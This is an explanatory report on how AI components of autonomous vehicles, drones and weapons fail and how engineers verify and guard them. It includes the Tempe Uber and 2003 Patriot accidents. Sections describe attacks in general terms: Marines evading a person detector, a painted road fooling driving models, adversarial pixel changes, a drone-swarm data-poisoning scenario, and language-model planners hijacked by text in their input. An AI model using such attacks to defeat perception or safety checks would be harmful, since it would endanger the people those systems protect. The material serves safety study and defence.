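# Failure modes, safety controls and verification for autonomous systems that use artificial intelligence

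## What is an autonomous system that uses AI, and why is it hard to show that one is safe?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in the world without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones, uncrewed boats and submarines, and some weapons. Many of them use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, often to recognise what a camera, radar or sonar has picked up. An AI component is a part of the system that uses AI to perceive, predict or decide. It is a learned component if its behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

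Engineers have long experience making dangerous machines safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites commercial jets as an example. In 2022 the fatality risk on jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The methods behind that record depend on specifying what each part should do and then checking that it does. No one has written such a specification for a component that learns its behavior from data, and an autonomous system may have no pilot or driver to catch what the checks missed.

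### Autonomy and AI

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, distinguishes autonomy from AI, two terms that people often use interchangeably. It defines autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine that can operate without external control, and AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. AI is therefore one way to get the delegated task done.

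A machine can have autonomy without AI, or the reverse. The guidebook's example, a driverless ground vehicle, has a learned vision component and a route planner that may run on hand-written rules. The department adds that such a vehicle could work without any machine learning. An AI program that advises a commander but moves nothing physical is outside the guidebook's scope. Autonomy can also be partial. The same vehicle might drive itself on clear roads, then pull over at roadworks and call a remote operator to steer it through.

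The distinction between an AI component and an autonomous system determines what a test result shows. Testers can measure an AI component by itself, without a particular use in mind, for example by the share of objects it labels correctly. They have to judge an autonomous system by whether it accomplishes its mission with the hardware, other software and people all in place. The department compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then in the air. It also warns that an integrated system can fail even when every component is "fully functioning".

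### One vehicle, from sonar to rudder

The department describes how such a machine works using a model of military decision-making, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It applies the model to an autonomous undersea vehicle, which might, for example, be searching a strait for mines.

It observes through its sensors. The sonar sends out a pulse and receives echoes, which signal-processing software samples, filters and combines into a digital picture. Depth gauges and navigation sensors add readings, and an acoustic receiver picks up messages. Much of this can be conventional engineering, although the result depends heavily on the water, the background noise and the calibration of the instruments.

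Orienting means working out what the readings represent, and a learned component often does this. For example, a recognition network labels a shape on the seabed as a mine, a rock or a lobster pot. Other software then combines this detection with earlier ones and adds the object to the vehicle's world model, its internal map of where things are.

Next the vehicle decides whether to circle back for a closer look, continue the search or surface to report. Each option uses time and battery. Planning software ranks the goals and settles conflicts between them, using written rules, an optimisation routine or another learned component. Finally the vehicle acts on the software's commands by turning the rudder, changing its buoyancy, dropping a marker or sending a message. Because the vehicle has moved, its sonar receives different echoes, and the cycle starts again.

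Only the first and last stages interact directly with the water. Orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so testers can run them in simulation across far more situations than they could stage at sea. However, the simulated sonar may be too clean, and the department lists testing with ideal inputs among the ways to overestimate a system. Errors in one stage also affect later stages. A late or miscalibrated reading can lead to a wrong label, and the planner then makes an otherwise reasonable decision based on false information about the seabed. The last stage can also interfere with the first. In one of the department's examples, an acoustic communications array interferes with a sonar sensor, so a vehicle may degrade its own sonar data when it sends a message.

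### Hazards, mishaps and the words around them

Safety engineers have established terms for these problems. In the following example, the vehicle has finished its search and must surface to report while a ferry is passing overhead.

| Term | Meaning | On the underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The places, weather, tasks and opponents for which people designed and approved the system | A strait 40 to 100 metres deep, with light shipping and no jamming |
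| Failure mode | A distinct way in which a component or system can go wrong | The recognition network labels the ferry's hull as surface waves |
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to harm | The vehicle is rising towards a ship that it has not registered |
| Mishap | An event in which harm occurs | The vehicle hits the ferry's propeller |
| Safety control | Any feature of design, operation or supervision that prevents a hazard or limits its harm | A fixed rule halts the ascent whenever the upward sonar returns a solid echo |
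| Verification | Checking that the system meets its stated requirements | Testers confirm that the vehicle stops 10 metres below any echo, as the requirement demands |
| Validation | Checking that the stated requirements are the right ones for the intended use | Testers ask whether 10 metres is enough under a large ship at speed |

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines "hazard" and "mishap" for every programme working under it. Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on those definitions, quotes the standard as saying that a mishap involves *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A torpedo that sinks a trawler by mistake has therefore caused a mishap, but one that sinks its intended target has not. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A death, or a loss above $10 million, counts as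 catastrophic, and the risk of a catastrophic mishap is rated medium or higher, however improbable the mishap is, until engineers eliminate the hazard.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to a mishap, which is an event. An underwater vehicle could therefore rise under ships fifty times without detecting them and still have no accidents on record, because it never happened to hit one.

How well a safety control works depends on how well its design suits the place where it is used. Underwater vehicles in trouble, for example, are commonly designed to drop their ballast and float up. This saves the vehicle in open water, but beneath a ferry it creates the hazard listed in the table. Armed forces make the problem harder because they habitually use equipment in conditions its designers didn't plan for. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for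 static targets such as buildings, which aircrews themselves worked out how to use against moving vehicles. With an autonomous system, the department expects that testers will largely be responsible for proving that a new use will work.

The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle that level together, and it may differ for the same aircraft in civilian and military service. The Department of Defense sets a stricter standard, under which proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist. Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet, so the academies' definition is the one engineers can use. But the department's standard explains why a long run of successful missions proves little about safety, since each mission shows only that the vehicle came through the conditions it met.

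### The missing specification

Ordinary software is verified against a specification, a written description of correct behaviour. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, distinguishes two kinds. An extensional specification gives the right output for each input, and an intensional one gives the rule or method by which the program must compute it. For the vehicle's depth-keeping software, the first could be a table of buoyancy commands for every depth and rate of descent, and the second could be the formula that generates them. With either, a tester can pick an input, find the correct answer and compare it with the software's output.

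Nobody can write such a table for "looks like a mine". Engineers instead collect sonar images, people label them, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, written $\theta$, until the average error on those images is small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The $n$ labelled images and the choice of penalty are the only specification of correct behaviour. Kroll and Berzins call this kind of specification inductively defined. The National Academies similarly describe the specification of a learned component as its set of training examples.

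The formula has two weaknesses. First, it measures error only on the $n$ examples, so it does not directly constrain the network's output for any other image, including every image the vehicle will record at sea. Even reducing the training error to zero would not change this. The academies note that statistical guarantees about new data exist, but rest on assumptions that fail in practice. Second, the formula minimises an average. If one training image in 10,000 shows a rare type of mine, missing all of them barely raises the network's average error, unless the designers have deliberately increased the penalty for those misses.

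A component can therefore score well in tests for the wrong reason. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a vision network that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. If stop signs were the only red things in the test images, testing with those images would not expose the fault.

Kroll and Berzins ask, "Without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Their partial answer is to set bounds. Engineers may be unable to state what the planner should do, but they can state a region it must never leave, such as any depth below 200 metres, and then argue that anything it does inside that region is safe. This gives testers something to check. The argument still depends on drawing the region correctly and on what "safe" means for that system, and Kroll and Berzins caution that the underlying assumptions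 are hard to validate and may change over time.

Machine learning is only partly responsible for this problem. Kroll and Berzins find a milder form of it in older, rule-based AI, where programmers write the individual rules but the behaviour emerges from their combination. The Department of Defense finds the problem in requirements for autonomous behaviour of any kind. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without bumping into things. Engineers who are not specialists in autonomy may write contradictory requirements, such as that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. Or they may list the objects to avoid and omit one that the arm later encounters. Designers use learned components largely where written rules have already failed, so the specification was often missing before they added a neural network.

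### Taking the operator away

The Department of Defense observes that plans for using a system traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. For example, a helmsman told to search a strait knows to keep clear of ferries. For an autonomous vehicle, somebody has to state each assumption explicitly.

The operator is also, in the department's terms, an independent layer of safety mitigation. Independence matters because of how chances multiply. Suppose that the software overlooks one dangerous situation in 100, and that a person watching would overlook one in ten, for unrelated reasons. Together they overlook one in 1,000. Without the person the figure returns to one in 100, and the software has to become ten times better merely to restore the earlier level of safety. (The numbers are invented; the multiplication holds only while the two sets of errors are unrelated.)

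Designers, developers and testers also take on responsibility for decisions that a trained user once made at sea. They must make these decisions months or years earlier, about situations they have to imagine. The department describes transferring operators' accumulated safety knowledge into a design as a massive undertaking. Participants in a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as their most critical challenge.

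How much protection human operators gave is debatable. The department itself reports that accidents with its systems kill several people every year, even with highly trained operators in charge. Kroll and Berzins add that people who merely supervise automation are often ineffective because they lose track of the machine's mode, stop attending to alarms, or lose the skills they would need to take over. A supervisor on shore therefore does not provide the same protection as a helmsman, especially when the vehicle is submerged and can exchange only slow acoustic messages.

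### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The National Academies explain the difficulty by comparing machine-learning error rates with those expected of safety-critical systems. They put the best computer-vision accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 97.0 per cent, and elsewhere in the study they describe an error rate of 5 per cent as excellent. A common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

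The 97.0 per cent figure comes from a 2019 paper on a family of networks called EfficientNet, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The one-in-a-billion target applies to the most critical functions, such as the electronic flight controls of an aircraft. A much looser target is enough for a traffic light or a survey vehicle in an empty sea.

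The two figures also measure different things. Accuracy on a benchmark is a proportion of decisions. The academies print the one-in-a-billion target without a unit, but in aviation and industrial safety standards a figure of that size is normally a rate of dangerous failures *per hour of operation*. One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. To get from errors per decision to failures per hour, an engineer needs two more quantities:

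dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × chance that a decision is wrong × chance that a wrong decision leads to danger

If the underwater vehicle's network classifies ten sonar images a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 97 per cent accuracy about 1,080 of them are wrong. Most would be harmless, such as labelling a rock as a lobster pot or making a mistake that is corrected with the next image a tenth of a second later. Meeting the one-in-a-billion target, though, would require that fewer than one in a trillion wrong decisions lead to danger. This calculation is only a rough guide, because errors cluster. A network that misreads a hull in one image will probably misread it in the next fifty, since the picture has barely changed.

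The benchmark score is also a poor estimate of accuracy at sea. Kroll and Berzins argue that a system necessarily performs worse in real use than in the laboratory, because a finite data set cannot fully represent an unbounded world. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, traffic, opponents and teammates can combine into billions or trillions of situations, far more than anyone could stage in trials.

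That leaves the most room for improvement in the last term of the product, the chance that a wrong decision leads to danger. This chance depends more on the whole machine than on the network. The National Academies therefore want engineers to build systems that meet the target even though their learned components never will. They suggest fault detection, extra sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to back up a camera, and components that report how uncertain they are about each answer. An extra sensor helps only if it still works in conditions where the camera fails, and an uncertainty report helps only if the component reports high uncertainty when it is wrong.

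## How do the AI components fail?

Designers need to know which kinds of error to expect in order to choose between such safeguards. Researchers working with the US Navy have made several lists of these errors, which cover most of what can go wrong but contain few measurements. Most measurements come from newer tests on object detectors, simulated cars and robot arms.

### Three lists from the Naval Postgraduate School

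Kroll and Berzins sort the hazards of AI into four classes: poor generalisation and measurement, bias, problems in how people and machines interact, and weak security. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), written for the officials who certify naval weapons, uses three categories. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project on air and missile defence, uses four.

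| What goes wrong | Kroll and Berzins | Nagy and Miller | Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component gives a wrong answer | Generalisation and measurement; bias, including drift over time | Faulty or poor recommendations | Errors in AI programming |
| People and machine work badly together | Complacency, confusion over modes, misplaced trust | Operators ignore, over-trust or misread the system | Human-machine interaction |
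| An opponent interferes | Security, supply chain and privacy | System under attack | Adversarial attack |
| Ordinary equipment breaks | No heading | No heading | Operational failure, such as a faulty launcher |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the sources are connected. Both 2021 papers credit their table of root causes to Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. She also supervised the students, and Miller was the project's second reader. Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, lists much the same causes. Kroll and Berzins worked at the same school but drew on research in statistics, bias and human factors.

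Kroll and Berzins focus on how well the data represent the world, so they discuss drift and misleading averages at length. Johnson's list follows the component from collecting and labelling data through training and use, which makes it more useful for finding simple mistakes. In one of Nagy and Miller's examples, a weapon that navigates by recognising landmarks will probably fly into a hillside because someone has labelled a turning point as 1,500 feet high instead of 1,500 metres.

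Nagy and Miller multiply 31 root causes by "at least 15" weapon functions to get 465 combinations for certifiers to assess. Their table lists only 13 functions, which would give 403, and they count over-reliance by operators as both a failure and a cause of failure. The total is the number of combinations to check and is a poor measure of risk. A badly chosen objective is only one of the 31 causes, and none of the lists has a heading for language models that write plans. Operator error, a large subject of its own, is on every list.

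### Situations the training never covered

A classifier can only choose from the categories its designers gave it. Kroll and Berzins point out that a classifier with $n$ categories will eventually encounter an object of kind $n+1$. It must then give a wrong answer, unless the designers added a working "none of the above" option. For example, if an enemy fields a new vehicle, the software may not detect that it is new.

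A component that steers can also act wrongly in an unfamiliar scene. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same road and traffic, but one contained a familiar scene and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally be. On the altered routes, the models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent relative to their scores on the familiar routes. The success rate of TransFuser++, which uses both cameras and lidar, fell from 78.5 to 61.1 per cent.

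Scores fell most where the right response was rare in the models' training, such as stopping and waiting because lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one run, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in front of it but still planned to drive on at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors. Its combined score on blocked roads still fell by 69.5 per cent, the worst result of the four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely.

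A rule-based driver's score fell only from 97.0 to 95.3 per cent. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenes, and it reads positions straight from the simulator. Its score therefore shows that the routes were passable, not that written rules would handle unexpected scenes better.

Real machines can also perform worse when conditions change. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outperformed it.

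### Distribution shift

Even if the training data include every kind of scene, accuracy can collapse when the mix of scenes changes. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a targeting system tested on land in a temperate climate, where dust clouds are rare, and then used by a navy near a desert.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector is right 99 per cent of the time in clear air and 70 per cent of the time in fog. If a share $q$ of the scenes is foggy, its overall accuracy is

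$$A(q) = 0.99(1-q) + 0.70q = 0.99 - 0.29q$$

A detector classifies 97.55 per cent of scenes correctly on a test set with 5 per cent fog, but only 84.5 per cent on a coast where half the scenes are foggy. Its error rate rises more than sixfold, although the detector itself is unchanged. Fog already accounted for about 60 per cent of the errors on the test set, but a single average hides this. Kroll and Berzins therefore recommend separate scores for each condition that matters. Someone who knows the intended use has to choose those conditions, because the data have no natural groups.

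Comparing products by their averages can also lead to the wrong choice. A rival detector that is right 97 per cent of the time in any weather would score lower than this one on the test set, but do better wherever more than about 7 per cent of scenes are foggy. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measured a similar reversal in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Under clean conditions, the model AVA-VLA had a slightly higher success rate than CogACT (95.00 against 94.00 per cent). With disturbances such as sensor errors and moved objects, CogACT had the higher rate (58.33 against 49.67 per cent). The seven models' success rates with disturbances were between 50 and 65 per cent of their clean rates.

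The 70 per cent figure for fog is invented, and real measurements vary widely. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), fog lowered the score of one widely used detector, YOLOv8m, by 0.15 per cent and had no measurable effect on a smaller version. Rain lowered the smaller version's score by 29 per cent. But *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a simulation study, found that fog density and the height of the sun were the two most damaging weather settings. "Fog" can mean anything from haze to a whiteout, so a designer needs a figure for the fog that the vehicle will meet.

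The evidence on darkness is more consistent. Night impaired detection the most in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*. In a small university project, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted a detector on clear daytime images to miss at most 20 per cent of objects, but at night it missed 28 to 36 per cent.

Moving the camera can make a robot arm fail at most of the tasks it previously did well. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that did well on a standard set of simulated tasks, changing one condition at a time. A new camera position cut UniVLA's success rate from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent, and a new starting pose for the arm cut $\pi_0$'s from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. Under the camera change, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time with a wrist camera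 and 16.8 per cent without one.

Newer models can still fail when the camera moves. A model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) resisted most changes but scored only 9.8 per cent when the camera moved. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a remedy on a physical robot by training it to produce consistent movements from different viewpoints. With the camera in an unfamiliar position, successes on a task involving a headphone stand rose from 5 to 14 out of 30 attempts. The robot closed a laptop lid, a larger and more forgiving target, in all 30 attempts.

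A change in the mix of scenes is easier to deal with than a change in the relationship between the input and the right answer, because engineers who know the new mix can recalculate the score. As an example of the second kind of change, Kroll and Berzins cite software that predicts sepsis in intensive-care patients. Several such tools lost accuracy over time in the hospital that used them, or worked badly in a different one, possibly because staff changed and recorded their decisions differently. Engineers can detect this kind of change only if someone keeps supplying correct answers for new cases, and few systems in the field get them.

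### Accidental cues

The network that stopped for anything red was a hypothetical example of a component relying on an accidental cue, but Kroll and Berzins mention real ones in studies that claimed to identify criminals from their faces. The pictures of criminals were often police mugshots, while the others came from everyday settings or the internet, so a model could separate the two groups by pose, clothing or background. Kroll and Berzins also retell a popular story, which they consider likely apocryphal, about a program that learned to tell Soviet tanks from others by the lighting in the photographs.

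Fei and colleagues documented an equivalent in robots. Rewording the instructions did relatively little damage, but this didn't show a good grasp of language. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed, so the model had been relying on the scene alone. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a newer model typically fails in the same way, by reverting to the task it was trained on.

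Testers can easily mistake a component that ignores an input for one that is robust to changes in it, because the score can stay level in both cases. To tell the difference, they have to change the input in a way that also changes the right answer.

### Misplaced confidence

Many networks give a percentage with each answer, and designers are tempted to treat it as the chance of being right. A classifier normally calculates it by producing a raw score $z_k$ for each category and rescaling the scores so that they add up to one:

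$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so subtracting ten from every score does not change them. With two categories, a gap of about 2.2 is enough for 90 per cent confidence, even if the object is unlike anything in the training data.

The standard test is calibration. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a robot is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds in 80 per cent of the attempts for which it reports 80 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level:

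$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

An experimental US Air Force program from 2021 fell far short of this standard. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described it to the news site Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" although its confidence was 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

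Both numbers come from a general's spoken summary, which gave no count of images. The viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is unclear which caused the poor performance. Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test with a different sensor. Still, a gap of 65 percentage points is too large for rough rounding to explain. With a gap that large, if the program referred a target to a person only when its confidence fell below 80 per cent, an obvious safety control, most of its mistakes could go through unreviewed.

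Robots add a difficulty because their tasks unfold over time. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that a robot can keep making confident movements after its gripper has missed the object. The robot was trained to imitate demonstrations, which does not teach it to recognize whether an attempt is succeeding.

Many current robot models give no usable probability because they generate a continuous movement instead of choosing among options. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) adds a separate confidence estimate for these models. It attaches random labels of +1 or −1 to each moment in a set of successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict them. Because the labels are random, the best the network can do is output their average for each situation. If a situation occurred $n$ times in the demonstrations, the expected square of that average is $1/n$, which is close to zero for a common situation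 and large for a rare one. A large squared output therefore indicates that the situation is unfamiliar. The network also takes timing into account, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift.

Huang and colleagues then used a small set of successes and failures to convert this measure into a probability of success. In simulation, handing over to an expert when the probability was low led to a higher success rate than never intervening. The method assumes that familiar situations usually end well, so it could raise false alarms in new but harmless situations and may miss a failure that looks like a normal attempt.

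### Deception and poisoned data

Unlike bad weather, an opponent will look for a component's weaknesses. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which US Marines played the opponents. The article retells an account by Phil Root of DARPA from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The Marines spent six days walking around in front of a person detector to provide training data. On the seventh day they tried to reach the robot that carried it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

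Eight attempts on one day are too few to estimate a detection rate. Still, a detector that caught half of all intruders would miss eight in a row only once in 256 tries, assuming the attempts were independent (the two under the box weren't). The detector had learned to recognize people walking. With a day to experiment, the Marines could exploit that without knowing anything about machine learning. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do by 2023.

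Gerstenecker and colleagues found that a picture could fool much newer driving models. They blocked a simulated road with a large wall, which carried a full-size image of a road in four out of five cases. The combined scores of the four best models fell from near perfect to zero. Several treated the printed road as a continuation of the real one. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although a picture of a road should not have affected its lidar, so an extra sensor doesn't protect a vehicle if the model hasn't learned to act on its data.

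Attackers can also make changes to an input that a person would barely notice. An image contains a huge number of pixel values, so many tiny adjustments that push a network's score in the same direction can add up to a different answer. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that all known defences had failed, though a recent advance had improved matters. They added that an opponent who can send questions to a model may learn enough about it to design such inputs.

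Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data so that the finished component behaves differently, perhaps only in circumstances that suit the attacker. Kroll and Berzins observe that victims usually discover data theft, but evidence of altered data is hard to find, so nobody knows how common poisoning is. Cruz and colleagues imagine a poisoning attack that doesn't require breaking into the system. An enemy repeatedly flies small swarms of harmless drones past an air-defence system that learns from experience. Once the system has learned to label such swarms as non-hostile, the enemy sends an armed one.

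### Objectives that leave something out

A component can do exactly what its designers asked and still be useless or dangerous if they asked for the wrong thing. Johnson lists this as optimising to the wrong cost function. For example, Taylor and colleagues found that their detector missed too many objects at night, so they lowered its confidence threshold until the misses were back within the 20 per cent limit. Because the target counted only missed objects, the detector met it while producing between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still make progress.

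Taylor and colleagues propose putting both errors into the objective. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms that designers would accept to avoid one missed object. The cost to minimise is then

$$\text{cost} = \lambda \times \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}$$

Suppose the detector has found something that is a real object with probability $p$. Ignoring it has an expected cost of $\lambda p$, and reporting it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Reporting is therefore the better choice whenever

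$$p \geq \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should report anything with at least a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The rule works only if $p$ is well calibrated. No formula can give $\lambda$, so someone has to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision, and the answer will differ between a delivery robot on a pavement and a lorry on a motorway.

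### Updates and continued learning

Engineers can keep a component current by retraining it or letting it learn in the field, but either way its old test results may no longer apply. Kroll and Berzins describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at cases it has not seen for a while because new learning overwrites the parameters that handled them. For example, a mine-hunting vehicle that spent a year learning over sand might lose accuracy over rock. Designers can limit how fast the parameters change, but then the component adapts more slowly.

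A system can also distort the data it learns from. "Predictive policing" software sends patrols to areas with many reported crimes. The patrols then report more crimes there, while other areas produce fewer reports because fewer officers are present, so each round of data seems to confirm the last. Kroll and Berzins suggest occasionally making choices that the model rates as worse, to collect information that the model did not influence.

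Even a routine update can cause a failure. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew downloading new data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times, and an error in the checksums, which should reveal missing data, makes the file appear complete. The weapon may now malfunction, and the crew has no way to check it. If a company or navy sends the same bad update to a whole fleet, every machine gets the fault at once.

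### Language models as planners

Some designers now use language models to turn a commander's or operator's request into a plan. These models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment of text, so they can produce a plausible plan that sends a convoy over a bridge that doesn't exist. Nothing in the process will catch this error unless the designers add a check against a map.

AI tools produced some unworkable plans in a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI Writes Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* (2025), human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets. The AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all of them would have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports hallucinations, which are facts that a model invents. The speed advantage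 depends on how long it takes to find the bad plans. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff spent writing theirs.

Language models can also be hijacked. They receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between the two, so they can follow a sentence on a sign, in a message or on a web page as if it were an instruction. In the Fail2Drive test, SimLingo, a driving model with a language component, was misled in a similar way when it adjusted its course to follow the printed picture of a road.

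Splitting the work between two models does not solve this by itself. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a system in which a planner rewrites the operator's request as simple steps, and a separate component turns those steps into movements without seeing the original wording. This made the robot's behavior very consistent when people phrased a request differently. But if the planner invented a step, or took one from a sign on the wall, the second component could not check it against the original request.

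## How do failures arise between people, machines and groups of machines?

When software cannot check its own plan, designers usually give the job to a person. That person has to notice any error, understand what the machine is doing and act before harm occurs. In two well-documented accidents, people with the authority to overrule a machine did not do so in time. Official investigators attributed much of this failure to how those people's organisations had set up the work.

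### The Tempe test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact.

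The software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", meaning an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

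The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had included this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to recheck and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. For that situation, the engineers had specified only an audible alert and a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

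The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the pause cost. The car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second when the software predicted the collision. If it had braked at once at its limit of 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been

$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. That is a best case, because another limit prevented the software from increasing its braking quickly. Under both limits the car would still have been doing more than 30 mph, so removing the pause alone would not have made the design safe.

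The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it seems to be working. Uber's test cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. Research that the NTSB cites found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails.

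Other protections were also missing. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When a British research centre restaged the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo with that braking system either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

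The operator was not an independent layer of protection either. Because the software usually worked well, she was more likely to look away, even when safety depended on her attention.

The silent pause also left her unable to tell what the car was doing, a problem known as mode confusion. A well-known case is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. The ship's satellite receiver lost its antenna connection and switched to estimating the position from speed and heading. The officers did not notice for more than a day and kept following a position that drifted steadily from the real one.

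### The Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system classified targets by written criteria, so these failures did not depend on machine learning.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the loss of a British jet on 22 March. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend when its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have.

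The battery sent the aircraft an electronic identification query and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered, had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. It also lacked the wider airspace picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming home.

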